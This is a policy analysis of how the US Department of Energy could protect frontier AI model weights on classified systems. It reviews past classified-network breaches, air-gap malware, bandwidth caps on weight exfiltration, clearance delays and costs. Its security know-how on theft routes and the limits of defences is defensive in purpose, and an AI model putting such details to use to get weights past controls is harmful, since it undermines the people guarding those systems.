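The public knows much less about how DOE's classified systems have fared since then. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) is one exception. In September 2025, DOE's enforcement office told the company, which runs NNSA's Nevada sites, that it would investigate the processing of classified information on unapproved computers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The notice opens an inquiry and does not establish a violation. But it points to a problem that approving computers cannot solve. A file on an unapproved machine, including a copy of model weights, would have none of the approved machine's protections.

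In July 2025, hackers reached NNSA through a zero-day in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft reported that three Chinese groups had been exploiting the software since at least July 7, and NNSA was one of hundreds of organizations affected (Salem 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). DOE's press secretary said the attack began affecting the department on July 18 and hit only a small number of systems, which he credited to DOE's wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, Cyber Daily reported.

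DOE has not publicly identified the networks involved. The attackers presumably came in over the internet, so the servers were almost certainly unclassified. Five days after the attack began, a person with knowledge of the matter told reporters that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025), though that is early to be certain of that.

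A similar breach followed in November 2026, when hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use for open-source intelligence (Starks 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). A person familiar with the matter said the breach did not affect classified systems (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Both cases fit the view that separating classified networks from the internet blocks this kind of attack, but neither shows what happens when an attacker tries to cross that gap.

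### Four breaches at other agencies

In 2008, an attacker got malware known as Agent.btz into the US military's classified networks, where it spread. A foreign intelligence agency supplied infected thumb drives to a military base, and someone plugged one into a laptop attached to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to *ETHERLED* (2022), a paper on attacks against isolated computers. *COVID-bit* (2022), a paper on the same subject, quotes a description of it as the most serious breach of the military's classified computers. It is not publicly known how long the malware went unnoticed or whether any classified files got out. The Pentagon banned thumb drives for more than a year.

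Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA, left Hawaii in May 2013 with secret files that the House Intelligence Committee later estimated at about 1.5 million documents. The committee dated his first bulk downloads to the summer of 2012, but the NSA learned what he had done mainly from the newspapers. His job gave him wide access, and nobody had to approve what he copied. After the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully put its new controls in place.

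The closest parallel to stealing model weights is a theft from the CIA. In the spring of 2016, Joshua Schulte, a software developer, copied a collection of the agency's hacking tools from a closed development network, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's internal review, completed that October, estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the system did not monitor users' activity or keep good server records.

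The reviewers found that staff shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, and that there were no effective controls on removable media. The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers added that if Schulte had stolen the tools for a foreign state instead of publishing them, the agency might still not have known.

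A server capped at 400 kilobytes an hour, of the kind RAND describes for level 3, would have taken about 51 years to release even 180 gigabytes. The cap would have helped only if the CIA had also blocked every other way to copy the files.

In the 2023 Discord leaks, Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared intelligence documents, some of them Top Secret, in an online chat group. He had been doing so for over a year before the press reported it. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some of them had failed to report it fully to security officials. Limits on how much data can leave a system would not have stopped him, because a few hundred pages contain very little data, but they would matter for model weights, which are too large to retype or photograph.

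### Would today's rules catch the same failures?

Some of DOE's current rules directly address cases like these. The table compares each failure with the published DOE rules and the closest measure on RAND's lists.

| Case | What failed | DOE's published rules now | Closest RAND measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos drives, 2000 | Tracking of removable drives | Left to site plans | Few, centrally managed copies (level 3) |
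| Los Alamos contract worker, 2006 | Monitoring and computer safeguards | Monitoring of data going in and out is mandatory; control of ports is local | USB ports removed or filled (level 4) |
| Santa Barbara, 2025 | Use of approved computers, if DOE confirms it | Mandatory, before and since | Weights only in protected setups (level 4) |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Software with an unknown flaw | Each office sets its own deadlines for updates | Independent security layers (level 3 and up) |
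| Military networks, 2008 | Control of thumb drives | The order only encourages safer settings; a separate CNSS policy may require more | No outside devices (level 5) |
| Snowden, 2013 | Limits on administrators | Extra controls, but no second approver for copying | Several people approve each copy (level 3) |
| CIA tools, 2016 | Monitoring and control of removable media | Monitoring is mandatory on all national security systems | Output-rate limit (levels 3 and 4) |
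| Discord, 2023 | Reporting by colleagues and supervisors | Insider threat program for all staff | Insider threat program (level 3) |

Monitoring has improved the most. The CIA network from which the tools were stolen would violate DOE's current insider threat order. But monitoring records a theft and may not stop it, and a thief can fill a drive in a few hours. DOE's public rules either omit the measures that would physically prevent copying, such as a second approver, sealed ports and a cap on output, or leave them to each site.

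### Malware built for isolated networks

ESET, a Slovak security company, found 17 sets of espionage tools built over 15 years to reach isolated networks, SecurityWeek reported. All of them used USB drives and ran on Windows. Four came to light in the first half of 2020, according to *ETHERLED*.

*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) counts only malware that sets up a hidden, offline way for the isolated system and the attacker to communicate. The count therefore leaves out insiders who carry files away, such as Schulte, and flaws that a supplier builds into equipment. It also counts tools rather than break-ins. One tool may have reached dozens of networks or none, so dividing 17 tools by 15 years does not give a yearly rate of successful attacks.

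Direct evidence shows that some succeeded. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET report on GoldenJackal, a group that stole sensitive information from European governments' isolated systems at least three times. *Mind The Gap*, a 2024 survey, lists other tools that spread by USB drive, including one that researchers reported in June 2023.

Researchers can also take years to find such tools. SecurityWeek noted that the oldest one in ESET's study dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. If a nine-year delay is at all typical, tools in use today may not become public until the 2030s.

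Every known tool uses USB drives, so a laboratory with strict rules on removable media is less exposed to them than one with loose rules. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas calls isolation helpful but "not a silver bullet", since attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor habits. The Windows finding is less informative. Supercomputers such as Venado run Linux, but the desktops that staff use to reach them may not. Security companies also have the best view of machines that run their products, which are mostly Windows computers.

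These tools move data slowly because they rely on someone carrying a drive between networks. If each trip could secretly carry 16 gigabytes, a thief would need 63 trips to steal a one-terabyte model, which would take more than a year at one trip a week. If the useful part of the weights is a tenth of their full size, as RAND advises defenders to assume, seven trips would be enough. Their size makes weights much harder to steal this way than documents, but a patient attacker could still do it if nobody checks what leaves on each drive.

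### How far to trust the record

In most of these cases, the defenders did not detect the loss themselves. A wildfire led to the discovery that the drives were missing in 2000, and a drug raid uncovered the theft in 2006. The Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira leaks became known because the secrets appeared in public. The government's own analysts found the intruder on a classified network only in the 2008 case.

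A spy working for a foreign state has no reason to publish stolen files, so most publicly known cases are the kind a state would not cause. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how often states quietly steal classified files.

Successful defenses also go underreported. Agencies rarely announce that they stopped a spy from getting in or blocked an infected drive, because the announcement would help the next attacker. DOE and the Defense Department run many classified systems, so eight or so known failures in 25 years could be a very good record. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases without knowing how many attacks there were.

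The cases are more informative about insiders. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira each acted alone, without a foreign service's money or training, against agencies that had clearances, guards and closed networks. RAND places insiders in OC3, so a system that fails to stop one does not meet level 3. The leaks are therefore evidence against the inferred score for SCI systems, which implies that they stop most OC3 attackers. Rules have tightened since each leak, but Teixeira's Discord leaks came a decade after Snowden's, when agencies already had insider threat programs.

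The hardest question is whether a well-run classified system could withstand a leading state's top-priority effort to remove terabytes of data. No public case involves such an effort, and the cases here provide only partial evidence. The 2008 infection is the only one in which a foreign state is known to have entered a classified US network, and its scale is unknown. Schulte, acting alone, took hundreds of gigabytes, and perhaps terabytes, from a closed network, and no one noticed for a year.

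### What AI-assisted hacking changes

The small firm that broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model attacked systems connected to the internet. An isolated network removes that route, so AI helps an attacker less there, but it still matters in several ways.

Staff have to check software updates and bring them into an isolated network by hand, so its machines often run older versions than machines on the internet. As AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws and write attacks, each day of delay becomes riskier. DOE's cybersecurity order lets each office set its own update deadlines, and a deadline that was reasonable in 2024 may now be too long.

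Isolation has also kept attackers from steering their malware in real time. New instructions had to arrive on the next drive, so the malware could do little beyond what its makers had planned. Malware that can make more decisions by itself would depend less on those instructions, although this is an inference, since none of the public cases from isolated networks involves it. Such malware would make approved-software lists more valuable, because they stop unapproved software from running, however capable it is.

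AI helps attackers most with compromising commercial software and hardware, where DOE has fewer ways to check what it buys. It helps them less with getting past a guard, passing a clearance investigation or carrying a drive through a search, which are the areas where DOE is strongest.

AI can also help defenders. DOE's monitoring tools presumably record far more keystrokes, screens and file transfers than people could read. An AI system could review all of them and flag an administrator who copies unusual amounts of data. It would have flagged behavior like Schulte's only if someone had already turned on logging.

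### What the cryptographic findings change

In 2026, AI companies found two separate sets of weaknesses in cryptography, and they affect classified networks differently.

The first set is mostly secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so no software update can repair them, and users have to switch to other cryptography. According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. The companies have told the government about the flaws but are not publishing their methods.

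Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several older methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. None of them is currently approved for national security systems, so a DOE laboratory that follows the current rules should not be relying on them to protect classified traffic.

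An isolated site may still rely on these methods indirectly, because some of them are widely used to sign software, which lets a buyer confirm that a program comes from its maker. Staff need that check for every update they carry in. If an attacker could forge a supplier's signature, an altered update could pass inspection and enter the network on approved media. A laboratory can reduce this risk by getting important software directly from the supplier, testing it on a separate machine and signing it again with its own approved method.

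In November, Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new cryptographic standards. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Ryan (2026) stresses in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

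A group of outside cryptographers agreed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, which no machine could ever perform. It is also much slower than attacks already known. The group expects others to improve it, though, and advises users to choose the strongest versions, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and build systems so that a failed method is easy to replace.

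That advice exposes a weakness in the SL5 draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different makers on links between sites, but the two could still use the same mathematical method. A breakthrough against that method would defeat both, so by RAND's definition they would count as one layer. A DOE laboratory could ask for devices that use different methods, if the NSA approves them.

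According to the NSA (2026), new commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to use quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and by 2030 operators are to phase out older systems that cannot. Until then, a foreign service can record encrypted traffic between laboratories in the hope of reading it later. This is a greater danger for weapon data, which stays sensitive for decades, than for model weights, which lose much of their value as better models appear.

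The copy of o3 at Los Alamos arrived in briefcases, so no one could have recorded its weights crossing a network on the way there. The questions and answers sent between Los Alamos and Livermore are more exposed, because they presumably travel over an encrypted long-distance line. Both sets of findings mean that such links become riskier over time, which strengthens the case for keeping the most sensitive systems inside one building, where secrecy does not depend on the mathematical assumptions behind encryption.

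## What would level 5 cost in speed, staff and money?

The burden of level 5 depends mostly on what people want to do with the weights. Keeping a model inside one building stops attackers from intercepting it on a long-distance line, but it also limits how people can work with it. A weapon designer who types questions at a terminal would notice little, while an AI researcher used to opening, changing and rerunning a model within minutes would lose most of that freedom.

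The table shows how the main changes in RAND's benchmark and the SL5 draft standard would affect four kinds of work. One of them, interpretability research, examines a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. No organization has publicly reported running a level 5 site, so the entries are inferences from the requirements.

| Change | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | Interpretability research | Ordinary use |
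|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Probably confined to one site | Data arrives by hand | No new tools on demand | No web search |
| Screened imports | Terabytes wait in staging | Short wait | Short wait for tools | Outside documents arrive late |
| Signed code only | Every program change needs testing | A menu of approved methods | Every experiment needs approval | No effect |
| No interactive coding | Slower repair of failed runs | Slower tuning | The largest loss of speed | No effect |
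| Two people present | Pairs on site at all hours | Pairs for each session | Pairs for each session | Pairs at the terminals |
| Cleared staff | Excludes many specialists | Excludes some | Excludes many specialists | Little effect at a weapons laboratory |
| Vetted hardware | Delays a very large order of chips | Delays a few racks | Delays a few racks | Delays a few racks |

### Work without an outside connection

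Machine learning programs rely on many free software packages, which developers usually download as they need them. On an isolated network, someone has to carry in each package and update. The model also cannot search the web or call an outside service, so the laboratory has to keep its own copies of any reference works the model should consult. Weapon designers already work under these restrictions.

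Data is a bigger burden. Thiergart and colleagues require screening of everything a model might take in, including prompts, test questions, configuration files, images and video. The cost depends on how often the software raises false alarms that a person has to review.

RAND cites a rumor that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. Ten terabytes of text is about 1.9 trillion words. If the detection software flagged one word in a million, a person reading 250 words a minute could read the flagged text in about 125 hours. If it flagged one in a thousand, the reading would take about 60 people a full year. The draft lets an organization review only a sample, which saves labor but lets more through unread. Staff would also have to rescan old data whenever the software improved significantly.

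A laboratory that only runs a finished model avoids most of this, because it brings in the weights once and a modest number of documents afterwards. A company that trains models faces all of it and is also limited in where it can train. When several data centers train one model together, they normally combine their corrections after every step. If the model has two terabytes of weights, one exchange of that size would take 93 days over a connection capped at two megabits per second.

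Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange results less often. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, describes one called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for, say, 100 steps before the sites compare results. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is still about 86 exchanges a day. With the SL5 draft's one exchange a day by courier, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps, so training at a single large site is the safer plan.

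### Signed code and interactive research

Researchers often work in notebooks, programs that let them run a line of code and see the result before writing the next. The draft bans notebooks near the weights, where only tested and signed code may run. Suppose a researcher tries 20 ideas in a day, each suggested by the result of the last. If testing and signing take one working day per idea, the same sequence takes four weeks, because the ideas can't be submitted together.

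Interpretability research suffers most because it produces so much data. A model with 100 layers that each hold 10,000 two-byte numbers per token would generate two megabytes of internal data per token, half a million times the size of the token itself. The data from a 1,000-token document would take more than two hours to pass through a two-megabit connection. The analysis would therefore have to run where the weights are stored, and researchers would get back only a summary.

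RAND is more permissive and lets researchers write any code they like inside an isolated network. That would keep their work fast, but a disloyal researcher could run any program against the weights. Under the draft's rules, a tester would first have to approve the program.

Researchers could also develop their methods on a public model of similar design and submit only the finished program for signing. That should work for tools that measure something common to most models. It would help less with studying behavior that appears only in the strongest models, which are the most likely to need level 5.

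Fine-tuning a model on a laboratory's own reports is easier, because a standard recipe is usually enough. Staff could approve one training program and let users supply the data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, sends more data across the boundary. If 10,000 practice sessions run at once and each sends out 50 tokens a second, they need 16 megabits per second. If nine-tenths of those tokens are the model's private reasoning and stay inside, the traffic falls to 1.6 megabits per second.

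RAND's alternative to an isolated network, a sealed device that runs a model but never releases its weights, also has costs. RAND left open how much freedom the device should allow in fine-tuning and whether staff should be able to copy weights to another device when demand rises. AI companies add machines as demand grows, so a ban on quick copying would force them to buy enough machines in advance to meet peak demand.

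### The output limit in numbers

The weights of a two-terabyte model total 16 trillion bits. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a thousand people, at about four bytes a token, takes 1.6 megabits per second. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the weights at different bandwidth caps if nobody noticed, and how many people each cap could serve at once. The third column assumes the useful part of the weights is a tenth of their full size, as RAND advises for planning.

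| Cap on output | Time to copy the full weights | Time to copy a tenth | People served at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 625,000 |
| 2 megabits per second | 93 days | 9 days | 1,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days | 625 |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years | 16 |

A cap of two megabits per second would comfortably serve the thousand users. A competent security team should notice a theft within 93 days, but might not within nine, especially if the theft started just before a holiday.

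The cap can be much tighter than the table suggests, because nobody reads 50 tokens a second, which is more than 2,000 words a minute. Suppose each of the thousand users takes 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words. Together they need 80 megabytes, which a 22-kilobit-per-second connection can deliver in eight hours. That speed is just under the last row of the table, RAND's suggested level 4 limit of 5 percent of the weights per year. But if all thousand users asked a question at once, each would receive less than one token a second until the queue cleared.

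Compression would shorten the queue. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the fact that text compresses much better than weights do. A language model can predict most of the next word, so the sender transmits only what the prediction misses. A second, less sensitive model outside the boundary makes the same predictions and rebuilds the text. According to the companion post, *Text compression can help secure model weights*, this shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. A thousand users at full speed would then need 160 kilobits per second instead of 1.6 megabits.

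More extreme methods lose information. In one, a small model drafts an answer and then asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits cross the boundary. This corrected 23 to 72 percent of the problems the small model got wrong on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Weapon designers should probably avoid such methods, since a small model could reconstruct a paragraph well and still get a number wrong.

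An output cap would protect a public service much less. The same post estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about one terabyte. A cap just high enough to serve customers would therefore delay a thief by about a day, or ten days with good compression.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed this defense in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He pointed out that a thief would struggle to use the whole connection, since customers would notice if their answers stopped or turned to nonsense. A thief who could use only a tenth of a two-megabit connection without being noticed would need two and a half years to copy the full two terabytes.

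Greenblatt later became less optimistic because companies had begun to release smaller models. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, which a two-megabit-per-second connection could transmit in under five days. He also warned that a cap would not stop an intruder from staying inside and using the model there.

### Why a shared supercomputer cannot take the cap

Simulations produce far more data than conversations. Suppose a weapons simulation produces 10 terabytes of results that a physicist wants to study on another machine. Transferring them over a two-megabit-per-second connection would take 463 days. Transferring them in an hour would require a connection of about 22 gigabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the two-terabyte model in 12 minutes.

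Heavy traffic also makes theft harder to detect. If physicists move 100 terabytes in a day, a copy of the weights adds 2 percent to the traffic, and an encrypted copy may look like any other large file. The same copy would stand out immediately on a connection that normally carries only chat answers.

A laboratory could put the simulations, their storage and the physicists' screens inside one boundary, so that the results never had to leave. But researchers from three laboratories share Venado, and this would shut out users at other sites. The laboratory could instead reserve part of the machine for the model, with its own storage, administrators and capped connection, but that would be almost the same as building a separate computer.

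### Clearances and the people who build models

An enclave at Los Alamos or Livermore could start with people who already hold Q clearances, but engineers from an AI company would probably have to apply and wait. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports that in 2026 a first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took 243 days on average. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

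These figures come from the Defense Department's system, but DOE clears its own people. DOE's Top Secret cases also took longer than its Secret ones in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). An exact DOE average may be unreliable, because GAO found inaccuracies in the timing data that the intelligence director's office collected for DOE in 2024.

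Government-wide clearance times look shorter, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, a first Top Secret clearance took 205 days and a Secret one 92, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Its next report, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026), puts the investigation for the highest-risk jobs at 60 days, down from 157, and estimates that about 80 percent of new staff start work on a preliminary decision. That decision does not by itself give them access to classified files.

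SCI approval can add to the wait. An industry representative complained at a March meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security that problems with SCI nominations had gone unresolved for more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

Citizenship is a harder obstacle than delay, because the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. Nobody publishes the share of foreign nationals among researchers at the leading AI companies, so the available figures are based on birthplace, not citizenship. A 2019 *South China Morning Post* article by Hu cited a Georgetown University finding that 59 percent of computer scientists with doctorates who worked in the United States were born abroad. All 11 researchers Meta named to its new Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still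 drives American research* (2025).

Many people born abroad have become citizens, but if half of that 59 percent had, about 30 of every 100 researchers would still be ineligible. A company could replace some of them, but a few may be the only people who fully understand some part of the training process. The remaining researchers might also have less reason to stay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already in the United States have mostly remained, but more of the talent now seems to stay in China from the start.

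Requiring staff to be cleared citizens would have little effect on a DOE laboratory that hosts a finished model. Company staff might need to visit for installation and serious faults, but the company could choose a handful of citizens and apply for their clearances a year ahead. If a company moved all its research to level 5, the same rule could remove a large part of its team.

### Guards, chips and a false alarm

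A round-the-clock post needs about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works roughly 1,800 of them. Keeping two people present at all times therefore takes about ten employees, who would cost $3 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, including overhead. At the same rate, RAND's level 4 security team of about 100 would cost $30 million a year. That would be a noticeable expense for a small laboratory project, though the project could share guards and specialists with the rest of the site. For a leading AI company, it would be a very small one.

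Chips for a few racks are also affordable. If an enclave needed ten racks at an assumed $4 million each, the hardware would cost $40 million. The building is harder to price because Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full shielding that the draft now specifies. The answers could change the cost several-fold.

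Sharing facilities can reduce the cost. Attendees at NISPPAC's March meeting also heard about an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems, so they don't have to build "expensive cleared facilities." Several AI companies could share one DOE site in the same way, although each would want assurance that the others could not reach its weights.

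Vetting hardware would add more delay than expense. The draft calls for testing a sample of AI chips before acceptance, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code, and for physically inspecting critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. If these checks took six months and chip makers released a new generation every year, the site could not use each generation until halfway to the next release. Buying from several suppliers, as the draft recommends where feasible, would reduce the risk from any one supplier, but engineers would have to maintain the model's software for more than one kind of chip.

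Strict rules can also be expensive when they cause a false alarm. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory after staff could not find two classified disks and a laser injured a student's eye. Some work did not resume until 2005. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that only their bar codes had been created. A 2005 GAO review reported cost estimates of about $120 million from the laboratory and about $370 million from NNSA.

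Under the assumptions above, either sum would pay for several small enclaves. The shutdown was costly because the records were poor and the response covered the whole laboratory. A separate enclave with a reliable inventory would limit both problems, since staff could close one room and check a short list.

### Three places to keep a model

DOE's classified computers are large enough to run a leading model but much smaller than the clusters that train one. Venado has 2,560 chips, and El Capitan, the much larger weapons supercomputer at Livermore, has about 44,500. In October 2025, Amazon said the cluster it had built for Anthropic contained nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. That is more than ten times El Capitan's count, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ in power.

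Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. With about 100 gigabytes of fast memory per chip, a two-terabyte model fits on around 20 chips, less than 1 percent of Venado, though serving many people at once takes more. DOE could therefore keep a finished model on a machine it already owns, in a small separate enclave, or in a new facility large enough to also train models.

| | Shared classified supercomputer | Separate weight enclave on a classified site | New facility on DOE land |
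|---|---|---|---|
| Tight output limit | Not workable | Workable | Workable if part of the design |
| People near the weights | Administrators of the whole machine | A small dedicated team | A large operating staff |
| Suitable work | Questions and fine-tuning | Questions and fine-tuning | Training as well |
| Cost | Little new hardware, but less time for simulations | Tens of millions of dollars, on the assumptions above | Tens of billions of dollars |
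| Delay | Months | Perhaps one to two years | Several years |

The shared machine has the advantage in speed. At Los Alamos, no more than about seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the model's use on Venado's classified network. The shared machine uses cleared staff, guards and an approval process that are already in place. But the model shares administrators and fast connections with everything else on the machine, which rules out the defense best suited to protecting weights.

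A separate enclave would keep the same guards and cleared users and add the output limit. Its administrators would have no other duties, and nobody else would need to enter the room. The delay in the table is an estimate that allows for shielding, chip inspection and a new authorization to operate. The enclave could start as an ordinary classified system and add the harder features, such as chips that protect weights from their own host computer, when manufacturers offer them.

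The table's figure for a new facility comes from Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The proposal would likewise start with small pilot sites. Nevo also asks intelligence agencies to speed up clearances for key industry staff, which would shorten one of the longest waits.

Of the three options, only a new facility could train a leading model from the start, so that no copy ever existed at a company. DOE already has a program that might supply the land. In July 2025, DOE chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited private developers to build there and hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027.

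These sites offer space, access to power and a chance of faster permits, but they do not automatically offer level 5 security. A commercial data center on DOE land would presumably follow the rules for classified systems only if it held classified information, and its tenant could connect it to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues stress that shielded rooms, capped connections and separate zones have to be in the plans before construction. DOE would have to impose those requirements on a developer early, and someone would have to pay for them.

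The November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission gives DOE a reason to set such requirements but no specific target. It directs the energy secretary to run the mission's computing platform under the applicable standards for classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must meet common security rules, including export controls. RAND defines its levels by the attacker a system must withstand. The order instead requires compliance with standards, so DOE could comply fully with a platform far below level 5.

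The order also gave DOE only 270 days to try to show a first working version of the platform, 27 days more than the average wait for a defense contractor's Top Secret clearance. Officials on that schedule would naturally choose computers and staff that already had approval, which favors shared machines over new enclaves.

### Are the costs exaggerated or prohibitive?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the cost of output limits, and Greenblatt's estimate fell between theirs. He gave a 25 percent chance that an output cap could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance that serious work on compression and caps would at least add a useful layer of defense.

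People who think the costs are exaggerated can point to measures already in use. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic reports that it requires two people to authorize access to weights and has put preliminary limits on outgoing traffic, while still serving the public. Those limits are presumably much looser than RAND's, but its customers evidently tolerate them. A company could also apply level 5 only to the few models that need it, so most of its staff and products could carry on as before.

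The opposing view is strongest on research. The Institute for Security and Technology concedes that reaching level 5 while staying productive and competitive would take unprecedented coordination among companies, data center operators and governments. A company can pay for guards and shielding, but it cannot easily recover the months its researchers spend waiting for approvals or replace colleagues who cannot get a clearance.

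A hypothetical example shows why a company might refuse level 5. Suppose the company leads its rivals by six months, and level 5 slows its research by a quarter. It would then make only nine months of progress each year, losing three months of its lead. A theft would erase at most six months. If the lead were all that mattered, level 5 would be worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by at least 50 percentage points.

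The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which was one of Nevo's reasons for wanting the government to step in. A government that counts that harm could reasonably accept a much slower pace than a company would.

A DOE laboratory that runs a finished model is in an easier position than either. Its staff are not racing to build the next model, and they already work with clearances, closed networks and searches at the door. The main new burdens would be a queue at busy times, a dedicated team and a room that costs tens of millions of dollars. Those sums are ordinary for a weapons laboratory, so cost is a weak reason for DOE to leave a valuable model on a shared machine.
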